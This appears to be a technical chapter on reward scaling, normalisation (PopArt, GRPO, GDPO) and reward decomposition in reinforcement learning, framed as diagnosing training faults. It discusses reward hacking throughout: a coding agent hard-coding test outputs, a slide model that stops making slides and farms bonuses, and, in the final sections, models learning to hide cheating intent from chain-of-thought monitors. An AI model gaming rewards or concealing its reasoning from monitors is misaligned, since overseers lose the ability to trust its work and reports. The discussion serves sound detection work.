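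Van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with raw scores. The typical size of an update varied between games by a factor of less than 100 with PopArt, almost 10,000 with clipping, and more than a million with neither. The agent with PopArt learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did at least as well as the agent trained with clipped rewards on 32 of the 57 games. The average improvement was 34 percentage points on a scale where 100% is human performance, but the median was 0.4 points.

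In some games, learning from raw scores worked less well than learning from clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, the agent with raw scores learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. The researchers attribute this partly to the discount, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that many Atari games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards regardless of their size. Clipping's good results on Atari are therefore weak evidence that it will work for other tasks.

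Scale matters even more when one network learns several tasks, because the task with the largest returns dominates the shared weights. Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 games, with separate PopArt statistics for each game. These are the median scores relative to a human player:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMPALA, without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% |
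| IMPALA, with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Giving each game its own scale makes all the games about equally important. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would be wrong for a designer who cares more about some tasks than others.

*ARROW* (2026) scales rewards by a fixed factor for each Atari game, set from earlier training on that game alone, because the agent did worse on games with smaller rewards without it. This avoids running statistics but requires knowing the tasks in advance. *K-Score* (2026) warns that running averages can be unreliable when rewards change as the agent learns, and instead treats each return as a noisy measurement of a hidden signal.

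PopArt corrects for large rewards better than for small ones. On Catch, an agent with PopArt scored 0.996 with rewards multiplied by 1,000, but with rewards divided by 1,000, agents with and without PopArt scored close to random. One possible reason is that implementations often set a minimum for σ, so they don't fully scale up small returns.

### Percentiles and compressing functions

A simpler method divides the rewards or errors by the spread of the returns, without subtracting the mean. Zero stays zero, but the method doesn't correct a large offset. *Return-based Scaling* describes a game with a large negative reward at every step, where the critic's estimates started near zero and could take 500 million frames before their average was accurate.

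Dividing by the spread can also harm learning when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent hasn't found any reward yet, and its estimated returns differ by about 0.001 only because the network is imprecise. Dividing by a spread of 0.001 turns these errors into advantages of about 1, as large as those from real rewards, so the agent learns from noise when it should be exploring.

DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined experience, deals with this by setting a floor. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, divide its advantages by

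max(1, S)

where S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme returns from setting the scale for all the others. The floor of 1 leaves small returns as they are, so noise of 0.001 stays at 0.001. But real rewards of 0.001 stay that small too, and a bonus for exploring may outweigh them.

For the critic, Hafner and colleagues compress the numbers that the network has to predict. They use the function symlog and its inverse, symexp:

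symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) · (e^|x| − 1)

Symlog hardly changes small numbers, but it turns 1,000 into 6.9 and 1 million into 13.8. If the network learns to predict symlog(G), applying symexp to its output gives an estimate on the original scale.

DreamerV3 compresses its predictions but not the reward itself, so its policy is still trained to maximise the original return. If a designer instead replaced the scores in Ms. Pac-Man with their symlogs, a pellet would be worth 3.3 and a 1,600-point ghost 7.4. Three pellets would then be worth more than the ghost, although it takes 64 to match it under the original scoring.

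Compressed predictions can be too low when returns vary by chance. If a return is 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half, its average is 500, but the average of the two symlogs is 3.45, which symexp turns into about 31. Hafner and colleagues therefore have the network predict rewards and returns by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of exponentially spaced values. The estimate is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. A target between two values is split between them, so a target of 4 between the values 0 and 10 counts as 60% for 0 and 40% for 10. This gives the right average, and the size of the update depends only on the probabilities, so a target of 1 million doesn't cause a larger update than a target of 1.

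DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. The agent combines many techniques, so its success doesn't show how much the scaling contributed.

### Rare catastrophes

Clipping hid the trading agent's rare losses, and it can also make serious harm count the same as a minor fault. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery, loses 1 for scuffing a parcel and loses 1,000 for injuring a person. It has a choice of two routes, and its designer clips each reward to between −1 and 1:

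| Route | True average per trip | Clipped average per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loading bay, with a scuffed parcel on 1 trip in 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Staff corridor, with an injury on 1 trip in 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 |

An injury and a scuffed parcel each cost 1 point after clipping, so the robot learns to take the staff corridor.

Clipping the critic's errors instead of the rewards has much the same effect. Suppose a situation leads to a return of −1,000 once in 1,000 times and 0 otherwise, so its true value is −1. If errors are clipped to between −1 and 1, the critic's estimate settles at about −0.001, where the upward and downward corrections balance.

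Dividing all rewards by the same number keeps an injury 1,000 times as bad as a scuffed parcel, but it doesn't make learning easy. Dividing by 1,000, for example, reduces the reward for a delivery to 0.001, the scale at which both agents failed on Catch. A critic that assigns probabilities to a list of values can represent both large and small rewards, but its training data must still include enough injuries, preferably simulated ones.

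The choice between clipping, rescaling and leaving rewards alone depends on whether their relative sizes mean something:

| Rewards | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- |
| One task, with rewards of similar size | Leave them alone and adjust the learning rate |
| Meaningful sizes that vary widely | Divide by one constant, and use a critic that can predict a wide range |
| Several tasks of equal importance | Give each task its own scale |
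| Arbitrary sizes, or high scores the designer doesn't trust | Clip |
| Rare but very serious harm | Keep the penalty's true size relative to the other rewards, checked with an indifference point |

### Scale within a group of responses

Language models trained with GRPO face a different version of the problem, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of responses:

A = (r − group mean) / group spread

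Multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change these advantages. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for ordinary policy-gradient methods with normalised returns. The proof also covers adding a constant to every reward, but only if the constant changes every return equally.

This rescaling can also give trivial differences the same weight as important ones. Suppose four patches by the coding agent pass every test and follow the conventions, but are 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens long. The length penalty makes their rewards 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. After normalisation, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Normalisation thus turns a reward difference of 0.03 between the shortest and longest patches into an advantage difference of 2.7. In the earlier group of four attempts, it turns the reward difference of 0.90 between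 the genuine fix and the honest failure into an advantage difference of only 1.9.

Some designers discard the size of rewards and keep only their order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which replaces each reward with its rank in the group. The rationale is that reward models learn from comparisons and only their rankings are trustworthy. Using ranks limits the effect of extreme scores, but it can treat a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 2.

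### Normalising each component separately

When a reward has several components, normalising their total can hide how many of them a response satisfied. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same and the response that satisfies both requirements gets no stronger an update than one that satisfies only one.

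Their method, also called GDPO, normalises each component within the group before adding them:

A = w₁ · (r₁ − mean₁)/spread₁ + w₂ · (r₂ − mean₂)/spread₂

With equal weights, a response that beats the other on both components now gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, while one that is better on only one component gets 0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so adding components doesn't make the updates larger. Rescaling within each group again would turn 1.41 back into 0.71.

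Separate normalisation also helps when components rank two responses in opposite orders. If one response scores 0 and 1 on two components and the other scores 1 and 0.02, their totals are 1 and 1.02. Normalising the totals turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Normalising each component before adding them gives both responses an advantage of zero, because each is better on one component and the normalised scores cancel. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the amplification of noise when totals are normalised as one reason for using GDPO.

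GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each response has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The researchers say that GDPO would not, but with equal weights, the two normalised scores for each response are opposites and add up to zero.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning, that GRPO can't distinguish responses with equal total rewards. If the weights correctly express what the designer wants, such responses are equally good and should be treated alike. The result therefore supports normalising reward components separately only if the designer doesn't trust the total.

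Liu, Dong and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to call outside programs correctly and in a set format. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, and these are the average results:

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO: normalise the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
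| GDPO: normalise each component | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% may be due to the components' different ranges. Correctness could vary by 6 points and format by only 1, so without division by the spread, a group whose responses differed only in format produced a small update. With a model twice the size, GDPO's lead over GRPO fell to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

Other groups also report benefits from GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), an image generator trained with GDPO improved by 10.5% on faithfulness to the prompt and 3.5% on a measure of human preference, while training on either reward alone worsened the other measure. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) use GDPO in *DECOMPOSER* to train a model that turns recorded notes into readable music programs, with one reward component for accuracy and one for readability.

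### How normalisation overrides the designer's weights

In the coding agent's reward, the weight of 0.1 means that 1,000 extra tokens cost as much as failing one of the ten tests. Dividing each component by its spread removes this exchange rate. If the designer multiplies the length by 0.1 before normalisation, the division cancels the 0.1 and length counts as much as the tests. If the designer applies the weight afterwards, length has a tenth of the tests' influence, however much the lengths vary. For the four original attempts, the advantages before any rescaling across the batch would be:

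| Attempt | Normalise the total | Normalise components, weights applied before | Normalise components, weights applied after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine fix | +0.71 | +0.32 | +0.92 |
| Hard-coded patch | +1.23 | +1.84 | +1.07 |
| Honest attempt that mostly fails | −1.17 | −2.05 | −0.90 |
| Patch that does nothing | −0.77 | −0.11 | −1.10 |

Applying the weights afterwards is an improvement because it ranks the honest attempt above the patch that does nothing. But the penalty for 1,000 tokens now depends on the other responses in the group and is larger when their lengths are similar.

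This is a serious problem for safety penalties. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers, points out that if safety is one of five normalised components, a response with a safety violation can still have a positive advantage. The penalty also shrinks as violations become more common. In a group of ten responses, a single violation gets a normalised safety score of −3. If five responses contain a violation, each of the five gets −1, and if all ten do, each gets 0, so normalisation removes the penalty entirely when every response is unsafe.

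Even when a designer weights rewards after normalisation, the model can fail to follow the intended priorities. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was easier to satisfy, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to meet it within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. With a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on the length reward had little effect on how often responses exceeded the limit, and only reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

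Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
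| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method improved on the starting model's accuracy. Making one reward depend on another expresses the designer's priority directly rather than through weights, but it relies on the correctness check. The coding agent's hard-coded patch passes all the tests, so it would still earn the reward for being short.

### When components conflict

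GDPO still adds the components' advantages together, so a response that does well on one and badly on another produces a weak update. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose removing such responses from training in *GD²PO*. Their strict version drops any response whose components have advantages with opposite signs. A milder version drops it if

|Σ wᵢAᵢ| / Σ |wᵢAᵢ|

is below a threshold. With equal weights and advantages of +1.2 and −1.0, this ratio is 0.2/2.2, or 0.09, which means that the two components almost cancel. They report better results than GDPO on tool calling and on balancing helpfulness with safety.

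The strict version would harm the coding agent. The genuine fix has an advantage of +0.99 on tests and −0.67 on length, so the filter would drop it. The hard-coded patch does well on both, so it would be the only attempt left with a positive advantage. If length had a weight of 0.1, the genuine fix would have a ratio of 0.87, and the milder version would keep it for most thresholds.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) opposes combining rewards at all. It argues that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere when they update the same policy. Its method, PRISM, trains one version of the policy for each reward and another that represents failures on any of them, all sharing one network. When the model writes, PRISM adds the token scores of the versions trained on rewards, with adjustable weights,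 and subtracts those of the failure version. Users can change the balance between rewards without retraining.

On two sets of science questions, PRISM's overall score for format and accuracy was 62.7 with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Most of this gain came from format. On the harder set, 81% of responses were in the correct format with PRISM and 26% with GDPO, while accuracy was 33% with PRISM and 28% with GDPO. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, PRISM led the best alternative by only 0.6 points. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but averaging that model's results in the same way as the others gives a lead of about 2.6 points.

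The comparison may also underrate GDPO. In the final step, Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO divides by each group's spread, while the original divides by the spread of the whole batch. If their experiments used that formula, the baseline lacked part of what distinguishes GDPO from GRPO. Their objection is still correct in principle, because when two reward components favour opposite changes to the policy, no scaling can make one update satisfy both.

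## Splitting a composite reward to find failures

Suppose the coding agent's designer finds its patches untidy and doubles the weight on format from 0.2 to 0.4. Over the next few hundred training steps the average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.63, which looks like progress. The averages of the weighted components show otherwise:

| Component | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tests passed | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
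| Format | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.25 |
| Length penalty | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.63 | +0.18 |

The patches are now tidier and a fifth as long, but they pass fewer tests. The learning algorithm is working correctly, because under these weights the gains in format and length add more than twice as much reward as the loss in tests removes. The designer can see this tradeoff only if the training program records the components separately.

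Keeping the parts of a reward apart in this way is known as decomposition. Designers can do it at three levels:

- Component logging records each component's value throughout training. It costs almost nothing, since the program has to compute the components anyway before adding them.
- Value decomposition gives the critic a separate estimate of future return for each component, which shows what the agent expects as well as what it has received.
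- Decision-level explanation compares two particular actions or responses component by component, to find out why the agent prefers one or why training favours it.

### What to record

A useful log includes each component before and after weighting. The weighted value shows how much a component contributes to the total, but it also changes whenever the designer adjusts that component's weight. In the example, doubling the format weight raised the weighted format component from 0.025 to 0.05 before the agent had learned anything.

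The same average can also come from very different results. If the agent's patches pass 35% of tests on average, every patch may pass about a third of its tests, or about a third of the patches may pass every test and the rest none. Recording the spread of scores, or the share of patches that pass all tests and the share that pass none, distinguishes these cases.

For language models trained without a critic, the log can also explain individual updates. Subtracting the group's average from each component splits a response's advantage into parts. Here are the parts for the four attempts at one bug from the start of the running example:

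| Attempt | Tests | Format | Length | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine fix | +0.45 | 0 | −0.11 | +0.34 |
| Hard-coded patch | +0.45 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.59 |
| Honest attempt that mostly fails | −0.35 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Patch that does nothing | −0.55 | 0 | +0.18 | −0.37 |

The hard-coded patch's lead over the genuine fix comes entirely from length. The empty patch also scores 0.39 higher than the honest attempt on length, which outweighs the honest attempt's 0.20 lead on the tests. If the algorithm then divides by the group's spread, every entry scales by the same factor, so the explanation still holds.

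### Why values can be split

An agent that acts over many steps needs more than this, because an action's consequences may arrive much later. Many critics therefore learn Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of components Rᵢ with weights wᵢ, then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢ · E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a)

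because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each component can be as complicated as the designer likes, as long as the components combine by addition. A length reward that depends on the answer being correct, for example, has to count as one component.

The component values don't include the weights, so a designer can calculate the current policy's score under different weights without retraining the critic. That score doesn't predict how the agent would behave after training on those weights.

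The split works only if every component's value assumes the same policy. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each letter or parcel it collects. The left door leads to two rooms, one with 10 letters and one with 10 parcels, and the robot has time for only one of them. The right door leads to a single room with 6 letters and 6 parcels. If one critic learns the most letters the robot could collect and another learns the most parcels, their estimates add up wrongly:

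| Door | Most letters | Most parcels | Sum | Most points the robot can really get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Right | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that chooses by the sum of the two estimates goes left and loses 2 points, because the letter estimate is calculated as if the robot will enter one room and the parcel estimate as if it will enter the other. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) gives this mismatch as the reason an earlier method, HRA, doesn't converge to the best overall policy.

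### A critic with one output per component

MacGlashan and colleagues convert an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a critic together, in three steps:

1. Give the critic one output for each reward component instead of one for the total.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual rule, using only that component's reward.
3. Add the outputs, with their weights, and improve the policy against the sum.

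SAC-D applies this to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. It treats the bonus for varied actions as one more component. A direct conversion learned noticeably worse than SAC, so SAC-D includes two corrections.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy trained to maximize estimated value tends to favor actions whose value is overestimated. Suppose one critic estimates the values of two components as 5 and 1, and the other estimates them as 2 and 3. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 2 + 1 = 3, although the critics' totals are 6 and 5. SAC-D instead uses both estimates from the critic with the lower total, which gives 2 + 3 = 5.

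The other correction deals with conflicts between the network's outputs. They share most of their weights, so an update that improves one prediction can make another worse. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) adjusts each update to help whichever component is doing worst.

On eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with both corrections did slightly better than SAC overall, although its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, it did worse than every other version at controlling a four-legged walker. Splitting the critic therefore doesn't have to make an agent worse, but it makes the critic's task harder, so a designer should compare the agent's performance with that of a version whose critic isn't split.

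### Measuring a component's influence

A large component value doesn't necessarily affect what the agent does. If a walking robot expects 50 points for staying upright whatever step it takes next, those points don't influence which step it chooses.

MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as the distance the agent's action would move if the component were absent. Measuring this exactly would mean training a new agent without each component. They approximate it by comparing single steps of policy improvement:

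Iᵢ(s) = ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i. The total values with and without component i differ by wᵢQᵢ, so the influence equals ‖wᵢ∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖, which is how steeply the component's weighted value changes around the chosen action. Dividing a component's influence by the sum of all components' influences gives its fractional influence.

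Suppose that, partway through training, lengthening the robot's stride changes the value of progress at a rate of 2.0, the value of staying upright at 0.1 and the value of saving energy at −0.4. The fractional influences are 80%, 4% and 16%. Fractional influence ignores the sign, so it doesn't show that a longer stride raises the value of progress but lowers the value of saving energy.

In one test run, a two-legged robot crossed an obstacle course with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. The reward had more influence than the penalty, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck and stood still rather than fall. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. The researchers suggest that the agent may have relied on them too much. Several other components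 never had much influence, so they may have been unnecessary.

### Design faults that the separate values exposed

MacGlashan and colleagues used the component values and the influence measure to diagnose three problems.

- Missing information: The lander's predictions generally matched the rewards it went on to receive, but not for the landing reward in the last moments of an attempt. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving that reward, and the agent's observations stay the same during the wait, so the critic couldn't tell how near the reward was. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving made the predictions much better.
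- Impossible predictions: A crash can only cost points, yet the critic sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash component. Forcing its predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret, although it didn't change how well the agent learned.
- A penalty that discouraged exploration: The two-legged robot tended to stand still early in training. The penalty for falling dominated its decisions, and it expected almost no reward for moving. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot moved significantly further during the first 200,000 updates.

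The walking result supports Knox and colleagues' advice to raise a collision penalty gradually. But the agents eventually learned both tasks well without any of these changes, so the examples show how to diagnose a fault more than how much diagnosing it helps. The component values are the critic's estimates, which can be wrong, as the crash example shows.

Separate values are most useful for algorithms whose policy learns from a critic's Q-values. GRPO has no critic, so a designer using it has only the component log and the split advantages.

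### Decomposition as explanation

Reward components can also help people outside the design team understand an agent. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) with 124 people who had never taken a course on AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, in which it made 14 decisions about which of four areas to attack. Some saw bars showing the agent's predictions for six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the predictions most. Others saw both or neither.

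The researchers then scored participants' descriptions of how the agent worked. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). However, only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly better than the group that saw neither. None of the groups got better at predicting the agent's next move during the session.

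The bars also exposed a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it attacked enemies, although it never seemed to attack a friendly fort if it had another choice. This happened because its training method included random exploratory moves in the value estimates. Only eight participants noticed the fault, all of whom had seen the reward bars. They were about one in eight of those who saw the bars, so showing people the evidence of a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it.

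*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked people which reward components an agent prioritised in a highway driving simulation and in a game with pills and ghosts. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both, but adding summaries of the agent's behaviour didn't improve them further.

Explanations based on reward show what an agent values, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that they need further steps before people can act on them. For a designer repairing an agent, those steps are mostly experiments, such as adding an observation or changing one weight and checking whether the suspicious pattern disappears.

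### A rising reward with no slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) describe a language model whose reward rose as it stopped doing its task. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to make slide presentations using 14 tools, including tools for searching the web, writing a slide and reviewing the whole presentation. They scored quality on six components, such as content and visual design, and each action's reward included any change in the combined score.

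The reward also had terms that didn't measure quality. A successful action added 0.01 points, a failed tool call in training could subtract 1, and output the program couldn't read subtracted 2. The tool for reviewing the slides always returned success, even if there were no slides.

| Training steps | Average reward | Highest reward | Presentations completed in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −0.750 | – |
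| 100–149 | −0.933 | −0.625 | – |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | −0.188 | 96% at step 200 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0.000 | 0% at step 300 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | 0.000 | – |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0.000 | 0% at step 1,000 |

At step 1,000, the model called the review tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, which earned it 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 points. A finished presentation of the quality reached at step 200 would have earned about 0.72 points from quality alone, so repeating the review call wasn't the best policy over a whole attempt. But it was safe, because the tools that did useful work could fail and lose points.

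Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the success bonus, the absence of a KL penalty, and having only two responses per group, which reduces every difference in reward to advantages of +1 and −1. They also describe the reward as potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy. That guarantee covers the changes in quality but not the success bonus.

The rise in reward probably came mostly from the disappearance of error penalties. Separate curves for quality, bonuses and penalties would have shown this, since the quality curve would have fallen to zero. Splitting quality into six parts didn't help by itself, because the fault was in other terms. A log therefore has to include every term that affects training, even a bonus of 0.01.

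The researchers also misread the wide spread of rewards at step 300. They first took it as a sign that the model was still trying varied approaches, but tests showed that the variety was left over from the original model. Some attempts received the highest recorded reward, exactly zero, because the model had successfully reviewed the slides and changed nothing.

### A component that levels off

A reward component can also stay flat because the model learns it later than the others. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tool calling, with separate rewards for correctness and format. The correctness reward climbed quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero during that time, then rose and levelled off much later.

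In a log, this looks a little like the coding agent's swap of tests for format, except that correctness stopped rising but didn't fall. He and colleagues call the pattern asynchronous learning, meaning the model learns different parts of the reward at different speeds, and they don't regard it as reward hacking.

Once the correctness score has levelled off, the small differences that remain between responses are mostly noise, which can still interfere with learning. Noise of 0.03 in one component can cancel an early improvement of 0.03 in another. Normalising the components separately makes this worse in one respect, because it enlarges the noise to the same size as real differences.

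Their remedy is to weight each component by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, both taken across a batch. If correctness has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its coefficient is about 0.02. If format has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.45, its coefficient is 1.5, so format gets about 99% of the weight. Across two model sizes and two training methods, this raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

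The gains are small, and the method can mislead diagnosis because a component also stops varying when the agent is stuck at the same score. If every patch passed exactly 35% of its tests, the coefficient for tests would be zero and the method would give all the weight to format and length. Levelling off doesn't show that a model has mastered the task, either. With ordinary training, He and colleagues' smaller model scored 32.6% on the benchmark, up from 31.3% before training.

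### Patterns and how to check them

A pattern in the log is a reason to look further, since the same curve can have several causes. These are the patterns from the examples, along with two others that designers may see:

| Pattern | What it suggests | Check that would confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total rises while the main component falls | The agent is trading the outcome for something easier | Compare the highest-scoring responses with earlier ones, then lower the other weights and see whether the main component recovers |
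| The total rises towards zero but quality doesn't improve | The agent avoids penalties by doing nothing useful | Count finished results and how often the agent repeats each action |
| One component levels off while another keeps rising | The agent learns them at different speeds, or is stuck on one | Test on new tasks, and see whether the flat component improves when trained alone |
| A component has never varied | It is too easy, too hard or broken | Score examples that are known to be good and bad |
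| Two components always move together | They may count the same outcome twice | Change one of them deliberately and see whether the other follows |
| A predicted value disagrees with the reward that follows | The critic lacks information or has learned a wrong value | Compare predictions with returns, then add the missing observation |
| A penalty dominates early decisions and the agent stays still | The penalty discourages exploration | Start its weight low and raise it gradually |

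The checks matter because the obvious repair can be wrong. A designer who mistook the slide model's loop for slow learning might have trained the model for longer, and one who mistook the early format curve in tool use for a fault might have raised a weight unnecessarily.

### Faults that no component reveals

A log contains only what somebody chose to measure. If no component measures security, every curve may look normal even when the coding agent's patches pass the tests but let attackers read private files. The sanity check for missing attributes can catch some omissions before training, but only those that someone thinks of.

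Components can also share an error. Language models score three of the six quality components in the slide experiment, with weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 2 out of a total of 10. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam assume that each of these scores has an independent error of about 0.10, which gives the total an error of

√(1.5² + 1.5² + 2²) × 0.10 / 10 ≈ 0.03

If all three judges made the same error each time, the combined error would be (1.5 + 1.5 + 2) × 0.10 / 10 = 0.05. The main danger, more than the larger error, is that the judges would appear to confirm one another. For instance, if they all overrate crowded slides, their three curves rise together.

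Splitting the reward can still miss cheating within a single component. If the agent hard-codes the expected outputs, the tests component rises just as it would for a genuine fix. A finer split can sometimes expose this. Wang and colleagues describe dividing the objective into explicit parts as one of the main ways to reduce the information lost in a single score. Their methods include rules and written criteria.

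*IR³* (2026) applies the idea to a learned reward, which it splits into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects hacking. The designer can then train on the quality part alone, subtract the hacking part, or cap the hacking part and increase the penalty whenever the model exceeds the cap. All three methods depend on assigning each feature to the right part, and a new exploit that looks like quality will end up in the quality part.

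Components aimed at particular cheats have a similar limit. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) added components against two faults in medical question answering: giving the answer directly and ignoring the required structure. The components made both faults less common while accuracy stayed good, but they cover only those two. Adding a component for every known cheat is worthwhile, but someone still has to discover the next one.

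### Measures kept out of the reward

To find faults that the components miss, a designer needs a held-out measure, which tracks performance but never contributes to the reward. For the coding agent, this could be a second set of tests, written by different people and kept where the agent can't read them. If the agent's pass rate rises from 0.50 to 0.80 on the ordinary tests but falls from 0.45 to 0.30 on the held-out tests, it is probably exploiting the ordinary tests. Beigi and colleagues used a complete test suite in this way to expose the loopholes in an incomplete one.

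A held-out measure has errors too, but training doesn't favour responses that exploit them. Once the designer adds the measure to the reward, training favours responses that score well on it, whether they do better work or exploit its errors. Scores on the measure will then probably rise, and the designer can no longer tell which caused the rise.

Evaluating a model with its own training reward has the same drawback. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam report that their best model scored 33% higher on quality than the starting model, but they computed that figure with the reward components used in training. The increase is good evidence that the model learned to raise those scores, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its slides.

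A designer can also make a held-out measure unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose 20 versions of the coding agent are equally good and each solves half of all bugs. If the designer tests each version on its own random sample of 100 bugs and picks the winner, chance will make the winner look about 9 percentage points better than it is. Testing the chosen version on fresh bugs gives an unbiased estimate.

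A model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, can also serve as a held-out measure. OpenAI reported in 2025 that reasoning models often state that they intend to cheat, and that another language model can read the reasoning and flag this. But when training strongly penalizes what the reasoning contains, a model can learn to hide its intention and continue to cheat, because leaving out an incriminating sentence is easier than solving the problem properly and avoids the penalty just as well. The monitor then flags fewer cheats even if the model cheats no less often.

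OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for training the company's most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. The graders can still penalize cheating that shows in the model's actions or answer, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning.

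This separation may be incomplete. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models can learn to disguise their reasoning even when graders see only the output. A model trained to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Training also reinforces innocent-looking reasoning if it tends to lead to answers that graders accept. The paper proposes two ways to reduce the effect.

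A held-out measure can therefore become less reliable even if nobody rewards it directly, so designers have to test the measure as well as the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such tests for chains of thought. During training and before deployment, the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.
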